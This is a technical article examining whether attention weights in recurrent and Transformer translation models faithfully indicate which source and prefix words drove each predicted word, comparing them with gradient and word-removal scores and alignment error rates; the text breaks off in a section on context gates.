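# Attention weights as word-relevance scores in neural machine translation

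## Translation models, attention and what a relevance score is

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate a sentence from one language into another, writing the translation one word at a time. Most of these networks use a component called attention. Before the network produces each word, attention assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each vector in a set, typically one per word of the original sentence, and blends the vectors in those proportions. People who want to know why a model chose a word often look at these numbers, called attention weights, and take a high one as a sign that the choice depended on the corresponding original word. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to translation and already described its weights as reflecting importance. Judging this interpretation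 requires a precise definition of "depended on", and so some account of how the models work.

### How a model writes a translation

Call the sentence to be translated the source sentence, $x = x_1, \dots, x_n$, and its translation $y = y_1, \dots, y_m$. The model assigns a probability to every possible $y$ given $x$. There are far too many sentences to score whole, so the model splits the job into next-word predictions by the chain rule of probability, as Stahlberg (2019) in *Neural Machine Translation* sets out:

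$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The network's encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and its decoder then runs once for each target word. At decoding step $t$, the decoder combines these vectors with the target prefix, meaning the words $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ already produced, and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One entry is chosen and added to the prefix, and the process repeats until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence token. The prediction at step $t$ can depend only on the source sentence and the target prefix, which together form the full context, $C_t$.

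One of Stahlberg's examples is the English sentence "history is a great teacher." and its German translation "die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer." At step 2 the prefix is only "die". The source word "history" supplies the meaning of the next word, but "die" also narrows the choice, since this form of the article normally goes with a feminine or plural noun. An explanation of why the model wrote "Geschichte" could reasonably mention both words.

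The chosen word is not always the most probable one. Many systems use beam search, which *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes as keeping the best few partial translations at every step and discarding the rest. A word that ranked second at its step can end up in the final translation because the words after it scored well. A useful explanation of a prediction therefore has to work for any $y_t$, including one the model ranked second.

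Networks compute with numbers, so each vocabulary entry has an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that the model looks up whenever the entry appears. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the network. Embeddings matter here because an experimenter can change them by any amount, such as shrinking the embedding of "history" by 1 percent or setting it to zero, which is impossible with the word itself.

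The entries in a translation model's vocabulary are often smaller than words. A fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words leaves out most names and compounds, so *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) splits rare words into pieces. Its method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. This joins frequent words into single symbols but leaves rare words in pieces. In the paper's toy example, the algorithm learns from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

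Attention assigns a weight to each piece, so getting one score per word requires a rule for combining the weights of a split word. Suppose a word in three pieces gets weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and an unsplit word gets 0.4. The split word scores higher than the unsplit one if we add its weights (0.6), but lower if we take the largest (0.3). Neither rule is obviously correct. Much of the literature uses "word" for "token", the general name for a vocabulary entry, whether a whole word or a piece, and the formulas below follow that usage.

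Decoders are usually trained by teacher forcing, in which the next input is always the correct word, whatever the decoder predicted. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates this with the French sentence "Ils regardent ." ("They are watching."). The decoder receives a start marker followed by "Ils", "regardent" and the full stop, and has to predict the same sequence shifted by one place: "Ils", "regardent", the full stop and an end marker. In actual use no correct word is available, so the decoder has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024), which credits teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser in 1989, calls this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

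Researchers face the same choice when they study a trained model. They can make it reproduce a human translation word by word (forced decoding) or let it generate its own (free decoding). Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, did both, because forced decoding may require explaining a word to which the model assigns a low probability, while free decoding produces sentences without human annotations. The prefix is part of $C_t$, so the two procedures can give different relevance scores for the same source sentence and model.

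### Attention in its general form

Attention needs a query vector $q$, a set of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ to compare it with, and a function $e$ that measures how well the query matches each of them. The softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum:

$$\alpha(q, v_i) = \frac{\exp e(q, v_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp e(q, v_j)}, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(q, v) = \sum_{i} \alpha(q, v_i)\, v_i$$

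If three vectors have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is then mostly the first vector, with some of the second mixed in.

Softmax makes these weights relative. Adding 5 to all three similarities leaves the weights unchanged. Adding a fourth vector with a similarity of 2 lowers the first weight from 0.67 to 0.40, although the first vector is the same. The weights have to add up to 1 even when none of the vectors is useful. A weight of 0.4 is therefore a share of a total whose size it doesn't show.

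Versions of attention differ in the similarity function. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network; others take the dot product of the two vectors, sometimes divided by the square root of their number of dimensions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer architecture, also gives each item a separate key and value. The model compares the key with the query to compute a weight, then multiplies the value by that weight. The vector that determines the weight can therefore differ from the one blended into the output.

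### What a relevance score is

A relevance score $\phi(w; y_t, C_t)$ is a number that measures how much the word $w$ in the full context matters to predicting $y_t$. The notation comes from *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018), which defined an explanation method as a function that assigns a real number to each position in an input text, given an output class. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this definition to translation by replacing the class with the target word and the input with the full context, then tested several such functions.

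Under this definition, $\phi(w; y_t, C_t) > \phi(w'; y_t, C_t)$ means that $w$ was more useful to the prediction than $w'$. Only the order of the scores has a fixed meaning, so a 0.4 from one method can't be compared with a 0.4 from another. Each score belongs to a position, so a word that occurs twice in the sentence gets two scores.

The attention score simply reuses a weight the model has already computed. If $q_t$ is the query at step $t$ and $v_w$ is the vector at the position of $w$, then

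$$\phi(w; y_t, C_t) = \alpha(q_t, v_w)$$

Using attention weights as relevance scores requires no extra computation, which is probably part of its appeal. It also requires a small assumption, that the weight on a vector inside the network can be applied to the word at that position.

Ding and colleagues point out that the model computes the attention weight before it chooses $y_t$, so the weight does not depend on $y_t$ even though $y_t$ appears in the formula. For example, a German translation of "Yesterday she left" can start with "gestern" (yesterday) or "sie" (she). At step 1 the attention weights are the same for both candidates, although the two words translate different parts of the source. According to Li, some later methods instead take the weights from the following step, when $y_t$ has become an input to the decoder.

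Gradient scores do respond to the target word. The gradient measures how fast the probability of $y_t$ changes as the embedding of $w$ moves slightly in each of its dimensions:

$$g(w, y_t) = \frac{\partial P(y_t \mid C_t)}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ stands for the word's embedding, and $g$ is a vector of the same length. There are two common ways to boil it down to one number. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of its entries:

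$$\phi(w; y_t, C_t) = \lVert g(w, y_t) \rVert_1$$

The weighted gradient takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$\phi(w; y_t, C_t) = g(w, y_t)^{\top} w$$

The gradient norm and the weighted gradient can differ. Suppose an embedding has two entries, 2 and −1, and the corresponding gradient entries are 0.1 and 0.3. The gradient norm is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The weighted gradient is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which would mean that the word counts slightly against the prediction. The norm measures sensitivity, so it is large whenever a small change to the embedding would move the probability in either direction. The weighted gradient is closer to a measure of the word's contribution. Ding and colleagues derive it by treating the embedding lookup as a row of switches, one per vocabulary entry, and differentiating with respect to the one switch that is on. It is also a linear estimate of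 how much the probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

Gradients give linear estimates of a word's effect, which fail when a model is highly nonlinear, as these models are. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early source for gradient scores on word embeddings, gives an example from sentiment classification. When a simple recurrent network was given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients emphasized the second clause. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, with high confidence, so it must have relied on the first clause. Saturation causes a related failure: when a prediction is so secure that small changes to the input barely affect it, the gradient is near zero even for a word the prediction depends on. Ding and colleagues reduce both problems by adding random noise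 to the embeddings several times and averaging the gradients.

The most direct method is to take the word away and see what happens. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, call the result the prediction difference:

$$\phi(w; y_t, C_t) = P(y_t \mid C_t) - P(y_t \mid C_t \setminus w)$$

The last term is the probability of $y_t$ without $w$. If "ist" has a probability of 0.90 with the whole context and 0.25 without "is", then "is" scores 0.65. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model gives $y_t$ a higher probability without the word.

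A word can be removed from the input by deleting it, which shifts the neighbouring words, or by replacing it, which keeps their positions but puts something else in its place. The 2019 paper compared two kinds of replacement, an embedding of all zeros and a random sample of other words with the results averaged. The zero embedding recovered links between source and target words about as accurately as fifty samples, in a fraction of the computing time. The paper suggests this is because training had already exposed the network to zeros through dropout, which switches off parts of the input at random.

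The same subtraction also scores words in the target prefix, so they can be compared with source words. In a Transformer translating Chinese and German into English, the highest-scoring word was in the source sentence for roughly seven in ten target words. For the rest, it was in the prefix, so a method that looks only at the source sentence would miss it.

Removal can also miss relevant words. If two context words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing because the other is still there, and both then score close to zero. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that per-word scores in general, not only this one, rest on what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They do not endorse the assumption, and translation gives good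 reason to doubt it, since an article, a noun and a verb ending often carry the same fact about number or gender.

### Three questions that get confused

In the German sentence, "großer" translates "great". A person explaining the translation would cite "great", but someone who knows German might add "teacher", because the ending "-er" agrees with the masculine noun "Lehrer". Nobody can tell from the sentence pair which words determined the model's prediction. They may have been those two, the prefix word "ein", or something no reader would think of.

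Research on word alignment addresses the translation question. An alignment is a set of links between source words and the target words that translate them. It describes the two sentences, regardless of which model or person produced them. The other two questions are about explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg supply the standard terms. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

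An explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to a person, and the reverse is also possible. Poerner and colleagues trained classifiers to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and one explanation method picked out the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics. A human annotator had not marked the name, but 11 of its 13 appearances in the collection were in the electronics group, so the classifier had probably learned to use it and the explanation was probably faithful.

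For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They exclude human-made gold labels for a similar reason, since these record what the model should have done. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether one is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

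By that standard, agreement with human word alignments is evidence about translation links and plausibility, and some evidence of faithfulness. When a model correctly translates a rare noun, the information probably came from the source noun, so a score that misses that noun is suspect. The inference is much weaker for an article or a preposition, which the prefix may have almost determined already.

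The usual measure of that agreement is the alignment error rate, or AER. A score first has to become a set of links, most simply by linking each target word to its highest-scoring source word. Human annotators provide two sets to compare it with: sure links, which a correct alignment must contain, and possible links, which it may contain. Every sure link also counts as possible. With $A$ for the proposed links, $S$ for the sure links and $P$ for the possible links,

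$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

where the bars count the links in a set. Lower is better. Suppose a method proposes four links for a sentence that has three sure ones. It finds all three, and its fourth link is not even possible. Then $|A \cap S| = 3$, $|A \cap P| = 3$, $|A| = 4$ and $|S| = 3$, so AER = 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14. Had the fourth link been possible, the numerator would have been 7 and the error zero. Papers usually multiply by 100 and would report the first case as 14.

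Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, thought AER misleading enough to abandon. With 100 proposed links and 100 sure ones, a method whose proposals include 50 sure links and no other possible links gets an AER of 0.5. A method that proposes 75 possible links, of which only 25 are sure, gets the same score, although it has missed 75 of the 100 sure links. Possible links can also be plentiful. The French–English data they used had 19,222, against 4,376 sure ones. This makes it easy to get a good AER by proposing only a few safe links. A method that must give every target word exactly one link, as in the simple conversion above, can't do this, but its AER can still fail to reflect the sure links it misses.

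AER also leaves out target words that the annotators linked to nothing in the source sentence. In an example from Li and colleagues, the English translation of a Chinese sentence about flight delays contains the phrase "as a result of", and none of those four words is linked to anything in the Chinese. Such words made up between 4.7 and 9.2 percent of the target words in the three test sets of the 2020 paper. The model still had to predict each of them from something in its context, but AER cannot score an explanation of what it used.

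## How recurrent attention scores source words

Early neural translation models compressed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-size vector and generated the translation from it. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was why such models did badly on long sentences. Their model, RNN-search, keeps one vector for each source word. At every decoding step, it combines these vectors again, in proportions set by the attention weights. On English–French news, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, while a comparable single-vector model scored 17.82.

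### RNN-search step by step

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It carries a state, which is a vector that it updates at each item using the item itself and the previous state. The encoder of RNN-search consists of two such networks. The forward network reads the source sentence from $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the backward network reads it from $x_n$ to $x_1$. Joining their states at position $i$ end to end gives the annotation of $x_i$:

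$$h_i = [\overrightarrow{h}_i \, ; \, \overleftarrow{h}_i]$$

The first half of each annotation $h_i$ summarises the words up to and including $x_i$, and the second half summarises $x_i$ and everything after it. Each annotation therefore carries information from the whole sentence, but it mostly reflects $x_i$ and the words near it because recurrent networks represent recent inputs better than distant ones.

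The decoder is a third recurrent network, with state $s_t$. At step $t$ a small network compares the decoder's previous state with each annotation and outputs a number, the energy:

$$e_{t,i} = v^{\top} \tanh(W s_{t-1} + U h_i)$$

Training adjusts $v$, $W$ and $U$ together with the rest of the model, using only pairs of sentences. Nobody labels which source word each target word translates. Softmax then turns the energies into weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ in the usual way, and the weighted sum of the annotations is the context vector $c_t$ (not to be confused with the full context $C_t$):

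$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}\, h_i$$

Finally the decoder updates its state and predicts the next word:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, c_t), \qquad P(y_t \mid C_t) = g(y_{t-1}, s_t, c_t)$$

Here $f$ is the recurrent update and $g$ is a small network that ends in a softmax over the vocabulary. In the version in the paper's appendix, $g$ takes $s_{t-1}$ instead of $s_t$. In both versions, the context vector is a direct input to the prediction.

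The relevance score of a source word is the weight on its annotation:

$$\phi(x_i; y_t, C_t) = \alpha(s_{t-1}, h_i)$$

Words in the target prefix get no score because this decoder does not attend to them. Li and colleagues, who state the score in this form, use a simplified notation for the model, $s_t = \mathrm{Attn}(s_{t-1}, h)$, which merges $c_t$ with $s_t$. Read literally, this notation would make the new decoder state just a weighted sum of annotations, and the weights would fully describe how it is formed. In the actual model, $c_t$ is one of three inputs to the new state, and the weights describe only $c_t$.

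### A worked example

Take the sentence "Yesterday she left" again, and let the energies at step 1 be 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 1.649 and 0.368, which add up to 9.406. Dividing by this total gives weights of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, so

$$c_1 = 0.786\,h_1 + 0.175\,h_2 + 0.039\,h_3$$

A reader may infer that the annotation of "Yesterday" has the largest share of the context vector, about 4.5 times that of "she". This ratio depends only on the gap of 1.5 between their energies, so it would be the same in a longer sentence with the same gap.

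The weights divide up $c_1$ but don't show how much the prediction depended on $c_1$ rather than on the decoder's previous state, so "Yesterday" doesn't necessarily account for 78.6 percent of the prediction. The weights also don't show that the model could do without "left". The backward network reads "left" first, so deleting it would change the annotations of the other two words too, and probably all the weights.

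The weights at step 1 also cannot reflect the choice between "gestern" and "sie". In RNN-search, the decoder computes $s_1$ without using $y_1$, and the weights at step 2 depend on $s_1$ and the annotations. By the paper's equations, the weights at step 2 are therefore the same for either word, and the choice first affects the weights at step 3.

Published accounts differ on this point. In *Nematus*, Sennrich, Firat and colleagues (2017) describe RNN-search as updating its state with each word as soon as it generates that word, which would bring the effect forward to step 2. Their toolkit, a widely used descendant of RNN-search, feeds $y_{t-1}$ into an intermediate state and uses that state as the query, so the timing is clear in that system. Comparing scores from two "RNN-search" systems therefore requires checking which version each one implements.

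No version has $y_t$ itself available when scoring source words, which can hurt the translation as well as the explanation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Target Foresight based Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "French unemployment rises again". A Nematus model attended to the Chinese noun for a number of people instead of the verb, and wrote "French unemployment rate rises again". They added a component that predicts the next word's part of speech and passes the prediction to the attention network. When it predicted a verb, the model attended to the Chinese verb and wrote "rises". BLEU on their development set rose from 38.65 to 40.63. The result suggests that attention weights influence which word the model writes, although the two models also differ in training and number of parameters.

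### Does the weight reflect importance?

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the weight "reflects the importance of the annotation" with respect to the previous state in deciding the next state and generating the target word. Part of this follows from the equations, since an annotation with a weight of zero adds nothing to $c_t$, and raising its weight raises its share.

How much $c_t$ itself matters is another question, and the decoder's update rule shows why the weights can't answer it:

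$$s_t = (1 - z_t) \circ s_{t-1} + z_t \circ \tilde{s}_t$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The candidate state $\tilde{s}_t$ depends on $c_t$, $y_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-1}$, and $z_t$ is a gate whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Where the gate is 0.1, the new state keeps 90 percent of its old value, so even an annotation with a weight of 0.99 can change it only a little. The weights could be the same at a step where the gate is 0.9. The annotation can still affect the output when the gate is near 0, since $c_t$ also goes straight to the output layer, but the weight doesn't measure how much the annotation affects either the state or the output.

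Source words can also affect a prediction without any weight at the current step. The decoder's initial state is computed from the backward network's state at position 1, after that network has read the whole source sentence. Later decoder states retain some information from earlier context vectors. A source word that had a large weight two steps ago may therefore still influence $y_t$ when its weight has dropped to almost zero.

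The phrase "with respect to the previous state" arguably allows for this. On that reading, the weight reflects what an annotation adds to what the decoder already has. This claim is defensible, but it is narrower than treating the weight as a relevance score, which applies to the whole prediction.

The paper supported its interpretation of the weights with four heat maps, grids with a column for each English word and a row for each French word, in which a brighter cell means a larger weight. One showed an arbitrary sentence, and the other three showed sentences drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. Where the order differs, the weight fell on the English words that matched the French in meaning. For "European Economic Area", which became "zone économique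 européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area" and then moved back one English word at a time for the next two French words.

In one example, the model translates "the man" as "l'homme". A conventional alignment links "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", but choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" requires knowing which noun follows. In the heat map, the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man", and Bahdanau et al. credit this for the correct choice of article.

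The weight on "man" may have determined the decoder's choice of "l'", but the heat map can't show whether it did. The backward network reads "man" just before "the", so the annotation of "the" already contains information about "man". The decoder could have put all its weight on "the" and still had the information it needed, so the weight on "man" may have been redundant. Testing this would require changing the weight or the word and checking whether the probability of "l'" falls.

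### Luong's variants

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, changed the order of operations. Their decoder first updates its state with $y_{t-1}$ and then uses the new state as the query. It combines the resulting context vector with that state to make the prediction:

$$\tilde{s}_t = \tanh(W_c [c_t ; s_t]), \qquad P(y_t \mid C_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s \tilde{s}_t)$$

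The relevance score becomes $\alpha(s_t, h_i)$. In the "Yesterday she left" example, the weights at step 2 can now depend on whether the first word was "gestern" or "sie".

The attention weights at step $t$ could explain either of two target words, because the most recent word in the query is $y_{t-1}$ and the decoder is about to predict $y_t$. When Luong and colleagues extracted word alignments from attention that compares the query with the source vectors, they assigned the weights at step $t$ to the input word, $y_{t-1}$. The relevance score assigns them to $y_t$ instead. The two conventions can give quite different explanations of the same word.

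The paper also tried several ways of computing the energy:

$$e_{t,i} = \begin{cases} s_t^{\top} h_i & \text{dot} \\ s_t^{\top} W h_i & \text{general} \\ v^{\top} \tanh(W [s_t ; h_i]) & \text{concat} \end{cases}$$

The concat score has essentially the form Bahdanau and colleagues used. The dot score has no parameters, so the encoder and decoder have to learn vectors that are directly comparable. The general score uses a learned matrix to map between the two sets of vectors.

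A fourth function, location, computes all the weights from the decoder state alone, as $\mathrm{softmax}(W s_t)$, so a position's weight does not depend directly on the source vector there. On English–German, its BLEU score was only slightly lower than dot's, at 18.1 against 18.6. The difference was clearer when the researchers used the most heavily weighted source word to help replace each unknown-word token in the output. This gained 1.9 points with dot but only 1.2 with location. A model can evidently translate about as well with weights that are worse at picking out the right word, so good translations are weak evidence that the weights identify the words that matter.

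In all of these models attention is global, meaning that every source position gets a weight. Luong and colleagues also proposed local attention, which picks a position $p_t$ and considers only the source words within $D$ places of it. They set $D$ to 10, for a window of at most 21 words. The simpler version assumes that the two languages run in parallel and sets $p_t = t$. The other predicts the position from the decoder state:

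$$p_t = n \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(v_p^{\top} \tanh(W_p s_t))$$

It then multiplies each weight by a bell-shaped factor centred on $p_t$:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \alpha(s_t, h_i)\, \exp\left(-\frac{(i - p_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{D}{2}$$

This was their best single model, with a BLEU score of 19.0 before repairing unknown words. Its weights need more careful interpretation, though. A word five places from $p_t$ keeps 61 percent of its original weight and one ten places away keeps 14 percent, however well either matches the query. The weights no longer add up to 1. A word outside the window gets no weight, even though it may have influenced the vectors of words inside it.

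### Whose credit is it?

In global attention too, each annotation mixes information from multiple source words, so a weight may reflect words other than the one at its position.

A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each annotation in "Yesterday she left" were a weighted average of the three words. Let $h_1$ be 0.5 "Yesterday", 0.4 "she" and 0.1 "left", let $h_2$ be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and let $h_3$ be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Attention still gives the annotations weights of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The context vector is then 0.432 "Yesterday", 0.435 "she" and 0.133 "left", so "she" contributes about as much as "Yesterday" even though its annotation has a weight of 0.175 rather than 0.786. Real encoders are nonlinear, so exact shares like these can't be recovered from them.

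Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, measured how much real annotations differ from the words they represent. They trained recurrent models between English and German and translated 100,000 sentences. For each occurrence of a word, they found the ten occurrences with the most similar annotations and compared them with the ten words whose embeddings were closest to that word's own. On average, the two lists shared only 18 percent of their entries for English and 24 percent for German. The overlap for English nouns was 14 percent.

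Ghader and Monz describe these figures as the share of an annotation's information that the embedding already captures. That description is too strong, because the encoder could rearrange information about a single word, and so change its nearest neighbours, without mixing in information about other words. Their other results do suggest such mixing. In the forward network the overlap fell steadily towards the end of the sentence, as one would expect if the state accumulates earlier words and retains less and less of the current one. Words with similar annotations also tended to occur in similar grammatical structures, more so than in a Transformer, and a word's embedding carries no information about the structure of a particular sentence.

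The mix of words reflected in each vector depends on the encoder. Luong and colleagues used a one-directional encoder and fed it the source sentence in reverse, so each vector contains information only about its own word and the words that come after it in the sentence. The same weight at the same position could therefore hide the influence of different neighbours in their model and in RNN-search.

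Ambiguous nouns offer a more direct test. The German noun "Stelle" can mean a job or a location, and a translator has to work out which from the rest of the sentence. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, expected a model to move some attention from an ambiguous noun to the words that resolve it. They ran a recurrent model on about 6,300 German sentences with such nouns and found no such shift. The average weight on an ambiguous noun was 0.63, against 0.62 for nouns in general and 0.48 for all unsplit words. In one sentence, the words for "guaranteed" and "people" showed that "Stelle" meant a job, and the model translated "Stelle" correctly with only a little weight on "people".

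Translations were also more accurate when the noun itself had a larger weight. Tang and colleagues conclude that the encoder had already put the clues into the noun's annotation. Some of the clues could instead have come through the decoder's state. A model can also often translate a word correctly by guessing its most common meaning, and 84 percent of the recurrent model's errors did involve senses that appeared fewer than 2,000 times in training. A follow-up paper, *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019), supports the conclusion about the encoder. A classifier trained to judge whether an ambiguous noun had been translated correctly did significantly better when given the encoder's vector for the noun than when given the noun's embedding.

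A heat map for "Stelle" would show the model using "Stelle", although the choice of "job" over "location" probably depended on "people" and "guaranteed". The weight is a reasonable guide to which word the model was translating, but a poor guide to which other words influenced the translation.

### Attending to the words themselves

Some models connect attention more directly to the source words. In one design from *Attention Focusing for Neural Machine Translation by Bridging Source and Target Embeddings* (2017), each source word's embedding is attached to its encoder vector. *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) keeps the usual context vector, but also uses the attention weights to average the source embeddings, and a small network proposes a target word from that average. This was meant to address the problem that a decoder working from context-laden vectors may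 write a word that fits the sentence but doesn't translate the source word. Both designs still use the encoder's mixed vectors, so they reduce but don't remove the uncertainty about which source word to credit.

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) removes the encoder. The decoder attends to the sum of each source word's embedding and a vector marking its position, so each attention weight applies to one word in one position. For example, if the decoder put a weight of 0.9 on "the" while writing "l'", none of that weight could reflect the next word, "man".

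On Finnish–English, a recurrent model scored 15.9 BLEU, compared with 12.5 without its encoder and 8.2 with the encoder but no attention. The encoder's mixing of information across source words makes the attention weights hard to interpret, but it also accounts for much of the translation quality. The clearer weights from the model without an encoder don't explain the full model's predictions, since the two models work differently.

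The paper used Transformers to test whether direct attention gives better word alignments. Without an encoder, the alignment error rate improved from 0.43 to 0.41 for German–English but worsened from 0.43 to 0.46 for Chinese–English. The weights in the encoder-free Transformer were more spread out in every layer, which the paper interprets as attention gathering context that an encoder would otherwise supply. This is a likely reason for the mixed result. Some of the weight then falls on words that help with a translation but are not what the target word translates, and the alignment error rate counts these as mistakes.

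## Why recurrent attention gives no score to words already translated

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a recurrent model translates the Chinese "zai niuyue" as "in New York". When the model predicts "York", it has already written "in New", and anyone who knows English would expect "New" to matter. The attention weights can't show whether it does, because they cover only "zai", "niuyue" and the end-of-sentence token. "New" reaches the prediction through parts of the network that have no attention weights.

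### Two routes around attention

In the appendix to their paper, Bahdanau and colleagues give the output layer of RNN-search as a sum of three terms, which a further layer and a softmax turn into probabilities:

$$\tilde{o}_t = U_o s_{t-1} + V_o E y_{t-1} + C_o c_t$$

Here $E y_{t-1}$ is the embedding of the previous target word, and $U_o$, $V_o$ and $C_o$ are learned matrices. Attention weights contribute only to the last term, $c_t$.

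The embedding of $y_{t-1}$ enters the sum directly, which is how "New" influences the prediction of "York". Earlier words, such as "in", influence it through the decoder state, which takes in one target word per step and can retain some information about all of them. In the version in the paper's main text, the output layer receives $s_t$ instead, so "New" influences the prediction both directly and through the decoder state.

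The state is a single vector of 1,000 numbers that mixes all these words with information from the source sentence. The computation doesn't assign a separate number to "in" or any other word in the prefix, so $\phi(y_j; y_t, C_t)$ is undefined for all of them. An undefined score is different from a score of zero, which would mean that the word didn't matter.

The prefix does influence the weights on source words through the attention query. In Nematus and the similar model in *Interactive Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (Meng, Lu et al., 2016), replacing "New" with another word could change the weight on "niuyue", but "New" would still have no weight.

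### What a heat map can't show

The weights on the source words add up to 1 at every step, even when the source hardly matters. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) created an extreme case in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. To train a translation model on text that existed only in the target language, they paired each sentence with a one-word dummy source. The source weights still added up to 1, although the context vector was uninformative and the network had to rely on the preceding target words.

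The same problem can affect the second word of a set phrase. Suppose "York" has only one competing word at step 3, and its log-odds are the sum of contributions from "New" and the context vector. In one model, "New" contributes 3 and the context vector contributes 1, so the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 0.98. Removing "New" would lower the probability to 0.73, while removing the context vector would lower it only to 0.95. In a second model, the two contributions are swapped, and so are the effects of removing them. Both models could give "niuyue" a weight of 0.90, because the weights show only how the context vector was formed. The heat map would be the same whether the model predicted "York" mostly from the source or mostly because "York" often follows "New".

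Image captioning offers some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Knowing When to Look*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) argue that ordinary attention has to select some part of the image for every word, even one that the previous words make predictable, such as "phone" after "talking on a cell". They let a recurrent captioning model also attend to an extra slot containing a vector from the decoder's own memory. The share of attention left for the image was over 0.9 for words like "red" and "woman", but much lower for "of" and relatively low for "phone". Without the extra slot, the attention for "of" was scattered around the edges of the image. The slot gets a single score for everything in memory, so it doesn't show how much "cell" contributed. The score also misses some of the memory's influence, because the decoder state goes directly to the output layer as well.

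A decoder that relies too little on the source can produce translations that have nothing to do with it, which *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) calls hallucinations. The pattern of the attention weights may help detect them, but probably not reliably. *Confidence through Attention* (Rikters and Fishel, 2017) turned the attention weights of recurrent models into a confidence score, which was useful for filtering training data but correlated only weakly with human judgements of the translations.

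Attention also can't rank the full context. It can rank "niuyue" above "zai", but it gives no score to "New". For this reason, Li and colleagues report no attention results for RNN-search in their comparison of explanation methods.

### Context gates

Older statistical systems had a null token, an imaginary source word for target words with no real counterpart. Bahdanau and colleagues saw an advantage in attention not needing one. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, instead considered the lack of a null token a shortcoming, because attention models had no way to control how they produced words such as "of" after "is fond".

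"Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation" first tests how much the source and the translated prefix each matter by scaling their inputs to the decoder state in a Chinese–English model. Halving the source contribution made translations shorter and more fluent, but less accurate. One fluent translation put exports at 58 billion dollars, where the source had 3.76 billion. When the prefix contribution was halved instead, the model repeated "the export of" until it hit the length limit, and most other translations also ran to the limit. Some of this damage may come from giving the network inputs unlike its training data. But the experiment left the direct path from $y_{t-1}$ to the output layer intact, so it removed less than half of the prefix's total influence.

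Their remedy was a context gate, a vector $k_t$ with entries between 0 and 1 that sets the balance at each step:

$$k_t = \sigma(W_k E y_{t-1} + U_k s_{t-1} + C_k c_t)$$

$$s_t = f\big((1 - k_t) \circ (W E y_{t-1} + U s_{t-1}) + k_t \circ C c_t\big)$$

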